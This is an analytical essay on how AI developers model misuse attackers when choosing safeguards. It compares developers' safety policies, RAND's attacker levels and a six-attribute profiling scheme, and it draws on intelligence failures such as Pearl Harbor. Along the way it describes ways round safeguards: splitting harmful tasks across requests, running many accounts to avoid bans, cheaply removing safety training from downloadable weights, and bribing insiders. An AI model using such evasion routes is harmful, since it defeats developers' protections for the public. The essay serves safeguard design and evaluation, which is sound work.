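# Choosing AI Safeguards When the Adversary Is Uncertain and Changing

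## What is an adversary model, and why do safeguards depend on it?

Misusing an AI system means deliberately using it to cause harm, for example to break into computers, commit fraud or get help with a biological weapon. AI companies choose protections against misuse before they release a model, when they do not yet know who will attack. They can test the model, but they have to make assumptions about the attackers.

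Anthropic, a US developer, faced this decision in 2026 with a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) reports that about 150 organisations received an early preview in April. Wider access depended on whether the company could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the June release of one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 went to the general public, with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic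 accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The company kept the same split in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Each part of this arrangement depends on a guess about the adversary. Passing some queries to a weaker model works if dangerous requests look dangerous, and restricting the other version to approved organisations works if attackers cannot infiltrate any of those organisations.

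### Terms

A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse of an AI system harder, rarer or less damaging. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body, uses the word for measures that prevent misuse. The broader definition is more useful because few safeguards prevent misuse completely, and those that only make an attacker spend more time, effort or money still matter.

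A threat model is a written account of who might cause harm, by what route, for what purpose and with what result. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives the example of an AI office assistant that can read and send a company's email. The route is a hidden instruction to the assistant, and the result is that private data reaches an outsider.

An adversary model is the part of a threat model that describes the attacker's skill, knowledge, money, organisation, time, aims and ability to adapt. CSET's example describes the attackers only as people "with some knowledge of the AI system" who want the data. That could be a bored student or an intelligence service, and a company would defend itself against them quite differently.

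Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with an AI system than with the other means available. It depends on the attacker as well as the model. A trained virologist may gain little from an explanation that would help a novice a great deal. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the assessment of misuse into three stages. The first is whether a system can do a harmful task at all, which is the only question evaluators can settle by testing the model alone. The second is how well the system does the task compared with other methods, and the third is whether anyone uses it that way in practice.

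CSET illustrates the danger of testing against the wrong adversary with a bank that hires a team to try to break into its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears a smooth talker who persuades an employee to open the door, it gives the team personnel files. A bank whose vault withstands the lockpicks may well feel safe, but it hasn't learned whether a smooth talker could get in.

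### How the main safeguards work

Refusal training teaches a model that already has its knowledge to decline dangerous requests. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes the usual training data as curated questions with good answers, and scores that people or other AI models give to the model's replies. Developers also attack their own model and train it to resist the attacks that worked. The dangerous knowledge mostly stays in the model, but the model becomes less likely to share it.

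Developers can remove dangerous material, such as certain virology papers, from the training data before the model learns from it. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, explains that a model cannot produce information absent from its original training unless someone trains it in later or supplies it in the conversation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments with this method as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback.

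Input and output filters are separate programs, often AI models themselves, that check what a user sends and what the model is about to return, and can block either. Account monitoring follows the user over time. According to Clifford, someone whose requests the filter keeps blocking may get a warning, reduced access or a ban. Identity checks tie the account to a real person or organisation, which makes a ban harder to escape. Some developers also limit the strongest functions to users they have vetted. Axios reports that OpenAI does this with its cyber-capable models, giving unrestricted access only to security researchers, government partners and corporate partners that it has approved.

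An attacker who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, can run the model without filters, account rules or any other safeguard the developer has placed around it. Developers therefore protect weights with access controls, staff vetting and isolated networks. The last safeguard is not to release the model, or to release it only to a few users.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* also lists testing before release as a current practice. Developers use the results to decide on release conditions and to design the other safeguards, though testing itself doesn't block anyone.

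### Three attackers

Attackers differ enormously in resources. A lone opportunist, an organised criminal group and a state-backed team cover much of the range. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, gives figures for attackers of roughly these kinds. Its lowest level is about one person with limited professional skill, several days and up to $1,000. A crime syndicate is comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. The lower of two state levels has 100 people, a year and up to $10 million. The higher has 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion, a million times the maximum budget at the lowest level.

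RAND built this scale to classify attackers who want to steal an AI company's secrets. It is best suited to protecting model weights, and it leaves out attackers' aims. For someone who misuses a chatbot through an ordinary account, knowledge of chemistry may matter more than hacking skill.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses. The entries below are therefore judgements based on how each safeguard works and the resources each attacker has.

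| Safeguard | Lone opportunist | Organised criminal group | State-backed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Stops most: they give up after a few refusals | Slows: members share whatever gets through | Slows a little: specialists can look for new weaknesses for months |
| Removal of dangerous training data | Stops most, on the removed subject: they cannot supply what is missing | Slows: the group must find the material and add it | Little effect: the team has its own experts |
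| Input and output filters | Stops most: they ask openly | Slows: the group disguises or divides its requests | Slows a little: the team can study the filter first |
| Account monitoring | Stops most: a ban ends their only account | Slows: new accounts cost money and time | Slows a little: the team can run many quiet accounts |
| Identity checks | Stops most: they do not want to leave a name | Slows: the group must buy or steal identities | Little effect: the team can set up a convincing front |
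| Access for vetted users only | Stops: they have no qualifying employer | Stops most: the group must take over an approved account | Slows: the team can recruit someone inside an approved organisation |
| Protection of weights | Stops, even at a basic level | Stops most, if the developer has planned for syndicates and insiders | Slows: a top-priority operation may succeed |
| Withholding release | Stops use of this model | Stops use of this model, unless the group steals it | Slows: the team can steal the model or build another |

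Refusals and filters work best against people who give up after a few tries. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report* update on safeguards, report that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. The figure comes from developers' own tests of models released up to July 2025, and the rate had been falling. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a newer filter blocks one particular jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) in over 99% of cases. That figure applies to attackers who repeat a known technique, but a state-backed team would look for a different one.

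Persistence helps an attacker much less if the model never learned the dangerous material. Removing that material from the training data doesn't stop attackers who already have the knowledge, but they also have the least to gain from the model.

Identity checks and vetting look weaker against an attacker that has its own organisation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list bribery, planted job candidates and front operations among the ways into an AI company, and the same methods would work on one of its approved customers. They word their claims about protecting model weights more cautiously at higher security levels. A third-level security system "can likely thwart" syndicates or insiders, while a fifth-level one "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations. Even perfect protection of the weights would not stop a customer from misusing the model through a normal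 account.

Withholding a model from release mainly delays attackers, because they can turn to other models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best freely downloadable models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

### One session, one account

Suppose a developer has an excellent filter that reads each conversation and blocks any that adds up to a harmful project. The design relies on the whole project appearing in one conversation. Bengio and colleagues describe attackers who break a harmful task into innocuous parts and ask for each part separately. The filter correctly passes every part because none is harmful by itself, and the attacker then combines the answers. Making the filter more accurate would not help, because it made no errors.

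The developer can respond by examining all the conversations on an account together. This defence assumes that an attacker has only one account. If an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, and every attempt has the same independent chance, that chance is about 7%. A rule that bans an account after five failed attempts then limits a person with one account to a 29% chance of success. Under the same rule, a person with ten accounts gets fifty attempts and a 97% chance. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failure and some requests may never get through, so these percentages are only an illustration. Identity checks could restore the limit, but only against attackers who cannot obtain ten identities.

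### Uncertainty and change

A developer can be wrong about who the attackers are, what they can do or what they intend, and evidence about one of these may not resolve the others. Verifying a user's name reveals little about their skill. If their questions show that they are skilled, the developer still learns little about their purpose. Bengio and colleagues point out that information about weaknesses in a country's defences against biological attack is useful for education and defence, but also to an attacker. Even developers who can test a model find it hard to judge what attackers could do with it. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the protections on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons.

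Known cases of misuse fill only some of the gaps. Goldstein and Sastry warn of selection effects, since people who misuse AI try to keep it secret. The cases investigators find therefore mostly involve people who hid their misuse badly.

Adversaries change over time, which is a different problem from uncertainty. Evidence about today's attackers reduces uncertainty, but it goes out of date. New attackers may appear, a criminal group can hire a chemist, and a government that only spied in peacetime may turn to sabotage in a war. Their tools change too. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens (fragments of words) for Fable 5 in June 2026 and $40 for the improved Fable 5.2 in November. A lone opportunist with $1,000 could buy 20 million tokens in June and 25 million from a better model in November, but an adversary model that recorded only the budget would miss this change.

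### Releases that cannot be undone

A wrong adversary model does more harm when the developer can no longer correct it. The developer usually can correct it if the AI model is hosted, meaning that it runs on computers the developer controls. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. A jailbreak prompted US export controls on the model, and by 1 July it was back in service with a new filter, as Poireault reports. A developer can change account rules within a day, because it only has to alter its own systems. However, an attacker keeps whatever the model provided before the correction.

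A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which puts off casual users, but anyone with a copy can keep and share it. The developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it. Users can also disable the filters and undo the refusal training. Clifford, writing in the GPT-4 era, cites a study that reversed the safety training of several of Meta's downloadable Llama models for under $200, a fifth of the budget RAND allows its weakest attacker. Removing dangerous data holds up better. Bengio and colleagues report that it can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences that developers add afterwards.

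An adversary model for published weights has to hold for as long as copies exist, against attackers who may not have formed a plan yet and tools that nobody has built. For a hosted model, it only has to hold until the next revision, unless someone steals the weights, in which case it also has to hold for as long as copies exist. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025.

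### Developers and platforms

An AI developer decides what its model learns and refuses, who may use it and how to guard the weights. A platform that hosts users or content, such as a social network or a model-sharing site, controls accounts, posts and uploads, but it can't make the developer's decisions when the model is someone else's. For example, a model-sharing site can ban models that users have modified for harmful purposes, and a social network can remove fake profiles and fraudulent advertisements.

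The developer of a hosted model and a social network see different parts of the misuse, so their adversary models should differ. The developer sees the requests but seldom learns how the answers are used, and its model should describe an attacker who wants a capability. The social network sees the finished material in circulation, without the requests behind it and often without knowing which model produced it. Its adversary model should describe an attacker who wants an audience or victims, and who may arrive with material from a downloaded model that no developer monitors.

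Bengio and colleagues find that limited information sharing between such companies makes it hard to determine which risks are most likely. It also means that when a developer bans a fraudster, the fraudster's social network accounts stay open unless one company alerts the other.

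## How do AI developers describe their adversaries now?

Many large AI developers publish a safety policy based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous AI ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Most thresholds refer to a type of attacker. For example, a company that promises to act when its model could help a novice build a weapon has to decide who counts as a novice, and then test whether the model could help such a person.

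*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collects the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' policies as of 21 April 2026. It covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The table summarizes its findings, with Anthropic's entry updated to July 2026.

| Developer | Attackers in CBRN misuse | Attackers in cyberattacks |
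|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | "Moderately skilled", such as undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds; a "well-resourced team" | None |
| Cohere | None | None |
| G42 | A person with only introductory biology experience | "A determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors" |
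| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of compute |
| Meta | Small cells of low or moderate skill; highly skilled, well-resourced groups | None directly, only work that takes expert teams a month or more |
| Microsoft | Low-skilled, medium-skilled and expert actors | From "low-skilled" to "well-resourced and expert" |
| Naver | None | None |
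| Nvidia | None | None |
| OpenAI | Novices, experts, terrorists | "Unilateral actors", "professional hackers" |
| xAI | At most a bare label | None |

Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker in either field. Anthropic's policy doesn't describe cyberattackers, which is more surprising because the company kept Mythos 5 from the general public over the model's hacking ability. The policy covers only the most catastrophic risks, and Anthropic deals with others elsewhere, so it may have an adversary model for hackers that isn't in the policy.

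Developers of downloadable models have published the least about the attackers they expect, although they have the most to lose from a wrong guess because they cannot take a model back after release. Zhang found that major developers of these models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely not described their attackers in public.

### Profiles and labels

Magic, which builds AI for programming, gives the most specific profile of the twelve. A tester could recruit good computer science students, give them three months and a compute budget of $1 million, and see how far they get. But the profile doesn't specify whether the student works alone or knows anything about a power station's control systems.

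A tester can't work out from the term "well-resourced" whom to recruit or what to buy. The term could describe a gang with $1 million or an intelligence service with $1 billion, and a safeguard that exhausts the gang's budget might barely delay the intelligence service.

Labels for skill cause a similar problem, because companies use different words for the same person. Anthropic counts an undergraduate science degree as a "basic" technical background. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which would probably include someone with that degree. Microsoft gives a science or engineering education as its example of a "medium-skilled" actor, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a compilation by METR, a nonprofit that studies AI risks. Someone comparing the policies could easily conclude that Microsoft worries about more capable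 people than OpenAI does.

The companies also measure uplift from different starting points. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021. For its higher weapons threshold, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. The same help to an attacker can therefore count as more uplift under one policy than under another.

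### The current texts

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* three times since the version Zhang surveyed. Version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it significantly helps individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds to produce and use known kinds of weapon. It reaches the higher one if a well-resourced team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

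Anthropic has repeatedly changed its description of the attacker at the higher threshold. In 2025 it was a "moderately resourced" state programme, and in April 2026 the example was a "moderately resourced" team with expert backing. Anthropic revised the threshold again in May to make the team "well-resourced", with a footnote giving the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international universities. The footnote is an improvement because testers can use it. But the earlier wording gave no figure, so an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic now has a richer attacker in mind or has only renamed the old one.

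OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, at version 2 since April 2025, refers to novices and experts in its biological and chemical thresholds. Its cyber thresholds mostly describe the model and the target, for example a model that automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". That makes some sense, since an attacker needs less skill when the model does all the work, but the attacker still chooses the target, pays for the computing and decides whether to try again after a failure.

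In May, OpenAI (2026) added a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet new laws, and kept its older framework as the foundation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a revision of the older framework in August. The announcement focuses on monitoring, alignment and the security of research systems, and does not promise a fuller account of human attackers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company was still using the existing version on 1 September, when it placed its Astra model at the critical cyber threshold.

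Zhang surveyed version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025. Its CBRN threshold concerns uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm "at severe scale", but the framework doesn't attach a budget or level of training to that label.

Meta replaced its *Frontier AI Framework* with an *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April 2026, just early enough for Zhang's survey to include it. METR preserves the older text, and both versions describe almost the same chemical and biological attackers: small cells of low or moderate skill, a well-resourced group of highly skilled people, and a group with "extensive resources". The passages that Zhang quotes from the new version do not define these terms any more precisely.

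### RAND's five levels

RAND's scale of attackers who might steal model weights, which supplied the budgets for the three attackers described earlier, is much more exact. Nevo and colleagues set it out for RAND in 2024. Zhang summarises its five levels of operational capacity:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professionals who seize an opportunity, such as one security specialist with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment.
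3. Organised cybercriminals, or insiders at the company.
4. Institutions with leading hacking abilities, on a routine operation.
5. The strongest of those institutions, on an operation that they put first.

Money, staff, knowledge, equipment and time generally rise together from one level to the next, which is reasonable for theft from a well-defended company.

Some developers already use RAND's scale to decide how well to guard their weights. Google DeepMind argues that the people who would gain most from its models' help with CBRN weapons are unlikely to pose as serious a threat to the weights as attackers at RAND's third level. DeepMind is treating misusers and thieves as separate attackers, and its argument holds only if no capable thief passes the weights on. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security at roughly RAND's fourth level for models that reach its higher weapons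 threshold.

### Zhang's six attributes

People who misuse a model through an ordinary account are often strong in some ways and weak in others. A biologist with a good laboratory but no money, for example, is hard to place on RAND's scale. Zhang therefore rates six attributes separately.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Middle tiers | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S1–S5) | Uses existing AI interfaces | Runs a model; builds systems around it; alters its weights | Achieves what the field thought impossible |
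| Prior domain knowledge (P1–P5) | None relevant | Follows protocols; plans an approach; solves problems independently | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity (C1–C5) | One person or a cluster of up to four | Informal group; group with defined roles; organisation with central command | Institution of 100 or more |
| Operational infrastructure (I1–I4) | Publicly available resources | Restricted or institutional access; own purpose-built facilities | Large, sustained facilities |
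| Financial capacity (F1–F5) | Under $1,000 | Up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T1–T5) | Under 24 hours | Up to a week; up to a month; up to six months | Over six months |

The tiers allow 12,500 combinations, though a developer would need only a handful. Users can also enter a range, such as T1–T3 for an adversary who gives up within a month.

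Zhang based the money tiers mainly on what past attackers spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo about $69 million. The evidence for the time tiers is weaker. It combines how long American terrorists spent planning with how long hackers spend inside a network before discovery, and Zhang acknowledges that these are different phases of an attack.

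The code's largest omission is an attacker's aims and ability to adapt, which Zhang left out deliberately because the code was meant to classify capacities. A gang that wants a ransom and a gang that wants to black out a city could have the same code. A company might deter the first gang with a high enough chance of losing money, but that risk would matter little to the second.

### A complete profile

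One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology. The table fills in the six attributes for this example, with suggestions for what a test would have to reproduce, and adds the two missing parts of an adversary model.

| Attribute | Tier | The attacker | A matching test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | S1 | Has used only ordinary chatbots | Participants use the standard interface |
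| Prior domain knowledge | P3 | Has graduate training in microbiology | Participants have research training |
| Organisational capacity | C1 | Works alone | Each participant works alone |
| Operational infrastructure | I2 | Can use a shared university laboratory | Tasks assume similar equipment |
| Financial capacity | F1 | Has less than $1,000 | All spending stays within that limit |
| Time horizon | T4 | Persists for one to six months | Participants have many sessions and time to learn the system |
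| Aims | Added | Wants to cause harm for ideological reasons | Participants continue after refusals |
| Ability to adapt | Added | Rewords requests and tries other models | Participants may do the same |

This person already knows much of what a textbook teaches, so a quiz on biological facts would be a poor test of uplift. Zhang recommends testing whether the model helps with planning, and using participants with real expertise instead of second-year undergraduates.

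Zhang codes the researcher as S2, the tier for people who run their own models, although the researcher is described as having minimal experience beyond consumer chatbots. S1 fits better. Zhang also puts a criminal gang that rents its infrastructure in the tier for attackers who own theirs. Other users will probably make similar mistakes, and Zhang reports no trial in which several people coded the same attacker independently. Still, anyone can find these errors by checking the code against the definitions, which would be impossible with a description like "moderately capable".

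### Why two tests of one model can disagree

Suppose a model completes a harmful task in 2% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. One team of testers assumes an impatient attacker, allows five attempts, and finds about a 10% chance of at least one success. Another assumes a patient attacker with money, allows a hundred attempts, and finds about an 87% chance. The first team may report that the model is fairly safe and the second that it is dangerous, though both measured correctly. If neither team describes the attacker it assumed, readers will look for a measurement error, even though the results differ only because of the number of attempts allowed.

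Real tests show the same sensitivity. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that models succeeded more often at cyber tasks when testers let them generate more text. Zhang concludes that earlier tests with small budgets underestimated what attackers could do.

The choice of participants also matters. In a March 2026 trial, novices with access to several AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only internet search. Experts who examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 judged that it could speed up research but could not produce truly new insights. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they do not strictly conflict, although someone could quote the trial as evidence of great danger and the expert review as reassurance. Even if they had used the same model, the trial would be relevant to attackers who lack knowledge and the expert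 review to attackers who already have it.

Unwritten assumptions about attackers can also undermine a company's promises. OpenAI promises tests that approximate the high end of what attackers could draw out of a model, and Microsoft promises to allow for attackers' resources. These are sensible aims, but outsiders cannot check whether a test was realistic unless they know which attacker it was meant to simulate.

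Careful assessors can disagree widely, as financial ratings show. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, whom Zhang cites, compared six agencies that score companies' environmental and social records. The correlations between agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Differences in what the agencies chose to assess accounted for 38% of the divergence.

Zhang proposes that developers record which attacker they are assuming before a test begins, as medical researchers register a trial before they know its results. This would stop a company from choosing a weaker attacker after seeing a worrying score. It would also show where companies disagree about which attackers matter, though it would not make them agree.

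### Is there a case for staying vague?

A company may want to keep its adversary model secret. If it announces that it has planned for attackers with up to $1 million, an attacker with $2 million learns that the safeguards may not be designed to stop them. Anthropic allows itself to remove material from its published risk reports when disclosing it could help someone cause harm.

This is a good reason to withhold some details from the public, but not to leave them unwritten. Anthropic discloses each time it removes details from a report, and it shares the complete reports with at least 200 employees. A company could do the same with a full attacker profile and also give it to outside reviewers. Many details are harmless anyway. Knowing about Magic's undergraduate, for example, would give an attacker almost no help in getting past a filter. In 2025 Anthropic even published a limit on its defences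 by excluding sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards.

The other defence of vagueness is that it allows flexibility. METR reports that Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because the science of assessing these risks is young. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and now asks developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe. It concedes that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

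The case for flexible wording is strong for tests and controls, which improve quickly. It is weaker for attackers, because an argument that a system is safe has to address particular attackers. Anthropic wants developers to specify which sorts of actors their arguments should address. Developers can also revise precise wording later. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and made its description of a well-resourced team more concrete during that time.

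Precise descriptions also carry a risk, because a company that prepares only for Magic's undergraduate could miss an experienced hacker with a tenth of the money. Vaguer wording would not prevent this, since the company's testers would still have to imagine a specific attacker. A few contrasting profiles would help more, with ranges instead of single figures where there is little evidence.

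## Why do intelligence services misjudge adversaries?

An AI developer can describe in detail the attackers it expects and still face different ones. Intelligence services have much longer experience of misjudging adversaries. They employ people who study one adversary for decades, and after a surprise attack governments often investigate and open their files. Scholars and former analysts have used those files to explain why capable people with good information still make this mistake.

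Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, separates two meanings of failure. A service fails in the first sense when events don't match its estimate, and in the second when its work is worse than one could reasonably expect given its information and means. An analyst, like a doctor, can make the most sensible judgment and still be wrong. Much of the argument about surprise attacks is over how often sensible analysis turns out to be wrong.

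### Pearl Harbor

Japan attacked the US fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, in December 1941, although American intelligence could read Japanese codes. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) asked how a country with so many warnings could be so unprepared. She distinguished signals, the pieces of evidence that point to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or contradictory evidence around them. After peace talks stalled in late November, American officials expected an attack somewhere, most likely in Southeast Asia. Some intercepted messages showed Japanese interest in Hawaii. Wohlstetter wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event, but an analyst reading these messages at the time had no obvious reason to pick them out.

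Collecting more evidence doesn't solve this problem, because it also brings in more noise. Some of the best evidence may also be the absence of a signal. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) models the weeks before the attack on Pearl Harbor and finds that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which the Americans misread. The paper adds that even an unlikely attack can justify a warning if it would do enough damage.

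### The Yom Kippur War

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. That day the CIA told the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, that war was unlikely, hours after he had learned from other sources that it had begun. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay in which Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, reconstructs the mistake.

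The analysts knew that both countries were mobilising. They took the movements for exercises, or for precautions against an Israeli attack, because they were confident about how Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, would reason. They assumed that a shrewd dictator would not start a war he knew he would lose badly. They thought Egypt would lose badly without an air force, and that it needed several more years to rebuild the one Israel had all but destroyed in 1967. The Israelis were closest to the scene and believed the same thing, which reassured the Americans.

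Sadat's government reinforced the argument that Egypt could not fight until it had rebuilt its air force, in what Davis calls a masterly deception campaign. Meanwhile, it planned to hold off Israeli aircraft with Soviet-supplied surface-to-air missiles. The deception was easy to believe because the air force really was weak.

The analysts also misunderstood what Sadat wanted, reasoning as if he needed to win. Jervis explains that Sadat wanted to fight well enough to convince Israel that things could not stay as they were, and to bring in the United States as a broker, rather than to win a massive military victory. Sadat was also convinced that he would lose power if he didn't risk a war to reopen negotiations over Sinai, which Israel had captured in 1967.

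A decade later, the supervisor of the CIA's Arab-Israeli military analysts told Davis that his team had been alert to the possibility of war but "decided not to panic until we saw 'X.'" When X happened, they decided to wait for Y. After Y, they did not want to get ahead of the Israelis, so they waited for Z. By the time they saw Z, the war was under way.

Analysts can miss a danger in this way even if they treat each report sensibly. Suppose they begin with a 5% chance of war, and X, Y and Z are independent signs, each twice as likely before a war as before an exercise. Any one of them raises the chance to about 10%, which is probably too low to justify an alarm, but all three raise it to about 30%. Analysts who explain away each sign before the next one arrives never get past 10%. The US intelligence community's own review of 1973 found that analysts had a similar habit of hastily comparing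 each day's reports with the previous day's, without considering the accumulated evidence as a whole.

Some people outside the team were more worried. The chairman of the intelligence community's warning committee was ready to issue a warning two weeks in a row. Each time he called in the CIA's Middle East experts and deferred to them, because they had long studied this one problem while he covered the whole world. A senior official who "smelled gun smoke" in the raw reports still sent the experts' reassuring assessment to Kissinger.

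In May 1973, the Israeli command thought an attack more likely than it would in October. When none came, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility. Betts (1978) records in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that Elazar complained he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. The false alarm left him unable to persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right.

### The paradox of expertise

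Davis uses the 1973 case to illustrate what he calls the paradox of expertise. Much of what experts know is how things usually go in one country or field, and most of the time things continue that way. But the same knowledge leads experts to dismiss early evidence of a break with the past, because they have more to unlearn than newcomers do.

In August 1978 the CIA's senior political analyst on Iran, who spoke Farsi and had worked on the country for more than twenty years, wrote that it was not in a revolutionary or even a "pre-revolutionary" situation. Five months later a revolution drove out the shah. On 9 November 1989, the day the Berlin Wall opened, CIA experts were explaining to President George H. W. Bush why it was unlikely to come down soon. One senior analyst who had got it wrong said afterwards that the more expertise his colleagues had, the longer they took to see what was happening.

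Review by colleagues can make the problem worse. Several months before the Berlin Wall fell, a CIA analyst circulated a draft arguing that German reunification was now a real possibility. His colleagues each asked for "small changes" to avoid overstatement, and a senior reviewer then removed nearly all of the argument from the key judgements. Each edit could have looked reasonable by itself.

Davis admits that anecdotes are no substitute for systematic studies, and his come mostly from cases in which the experts were wrong. The evidence in Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (CIA, 1999) supports the more modest claim that expertise does not protect people from common errors of reasoning. Betts accepts the paradox only for unusual situations. He wrote in a later book that experts usually predict better than people who know less (the book is described in the Federation of American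 Scientists' *In Print Enemies of Intelligence*, 2007). A service that replaced its experts with newcomers would probably make more mistakes in most years.

### Can better analysis prevent surprise?

Jervis, who investigated the Iran failure for the CIA, judges the analysts less harshly than most critics do. People have to interpret ambiguous reports using what they already believe, and most of the conclusions they reach this way are right. When scientists get a result that contradicts a basic law, they reject the data, usually with good reason. Jervis thinks the same habit misled analysts about Iraq's weapons in 2002, because the wrong answer was much more plausible than the truth. In both cases, he argues, better work would have made the estimates less certain but would not have reversed them.

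He still finds serious faults in the analysts' work. They left crucial assumptions unexamined, seldom asked what evidence they should expect to see if they were right, and relied on beliefs that no evidence could disprove. The 1973 analysts came close to the last of these because they could explain almost any troop movement as an exercise.

Betts argues that no reform can eliminate failure, because a remedy for one error often causes another. Before the Yom Kippur War in 1973, officials disregarded warning signs that contradicted finished assessments. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, they concentrated on the latest raw reports at the expense of careful analysis. A rule to trust raw reports would have helped in the first case and hurt in the second. Reorganisation may not prevent failure either. After the 1973 war, Israelis proposed a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a central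 evaluation unit and several other changes, but the American system had a counterpart to each and had also failed to foresee the war.

Warning more often can lead people to ignore the warnings. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office man who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and was "only wrong twice". His yearly forecasts were right about 96% of the time, but they gave no warning of either world war. A colleague who predicted war every year would have been right about both, but after eleven false alarms few people would have listened to him in 1914. Even a correct warning can look false, because an attacker who sees the defender prepare may call off the attack.

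Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws a paradox from Betts's work: accurate signals are always available before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable. A service can still prevent many surprises, even if it can never prevent all of them, and Betts himself recommends gradual reforms.

### Making imagination routine

The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the official US report on the attacks of 11 September 2001, expresses more confidence in procedure. The al-Qaeda attackers were too few to fill a platoon, and their resources were trivial by a government's standards. Until then, al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. The commission found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and it discussed imagination first.

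Several officials had imagined aircraft being used as weapons. In August 1999, Federal Aviation Administration analysts included a suicide hijacking in a short list of scenarios, but judged it unlikely because it would give al-Qaeda no chance to negotiate for the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from their main subject, a war in Korea. Nobody was responsible for sharing such ideas between offices, testing them and preparing for them.

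The 9/11 Commission therefore wanted to make imagination routine, even bureaucratic. It pointed to four steps that analysts had developed after Pearl Harbor, mainly for watching the Soviet Union, and explained what each could have done in 2001:

1. Think through how an adversary might launch a surprise attack. Analysts who looked at a suicide hijacking from al-Qaeda's side would soon have noticed its main difficulty, which was finding someone willing to die who could fly a large jet.
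2. Identify signs of the most dangerous possibilities, such as suspected terrorists taking flight training or trying to buy advanced simulators.
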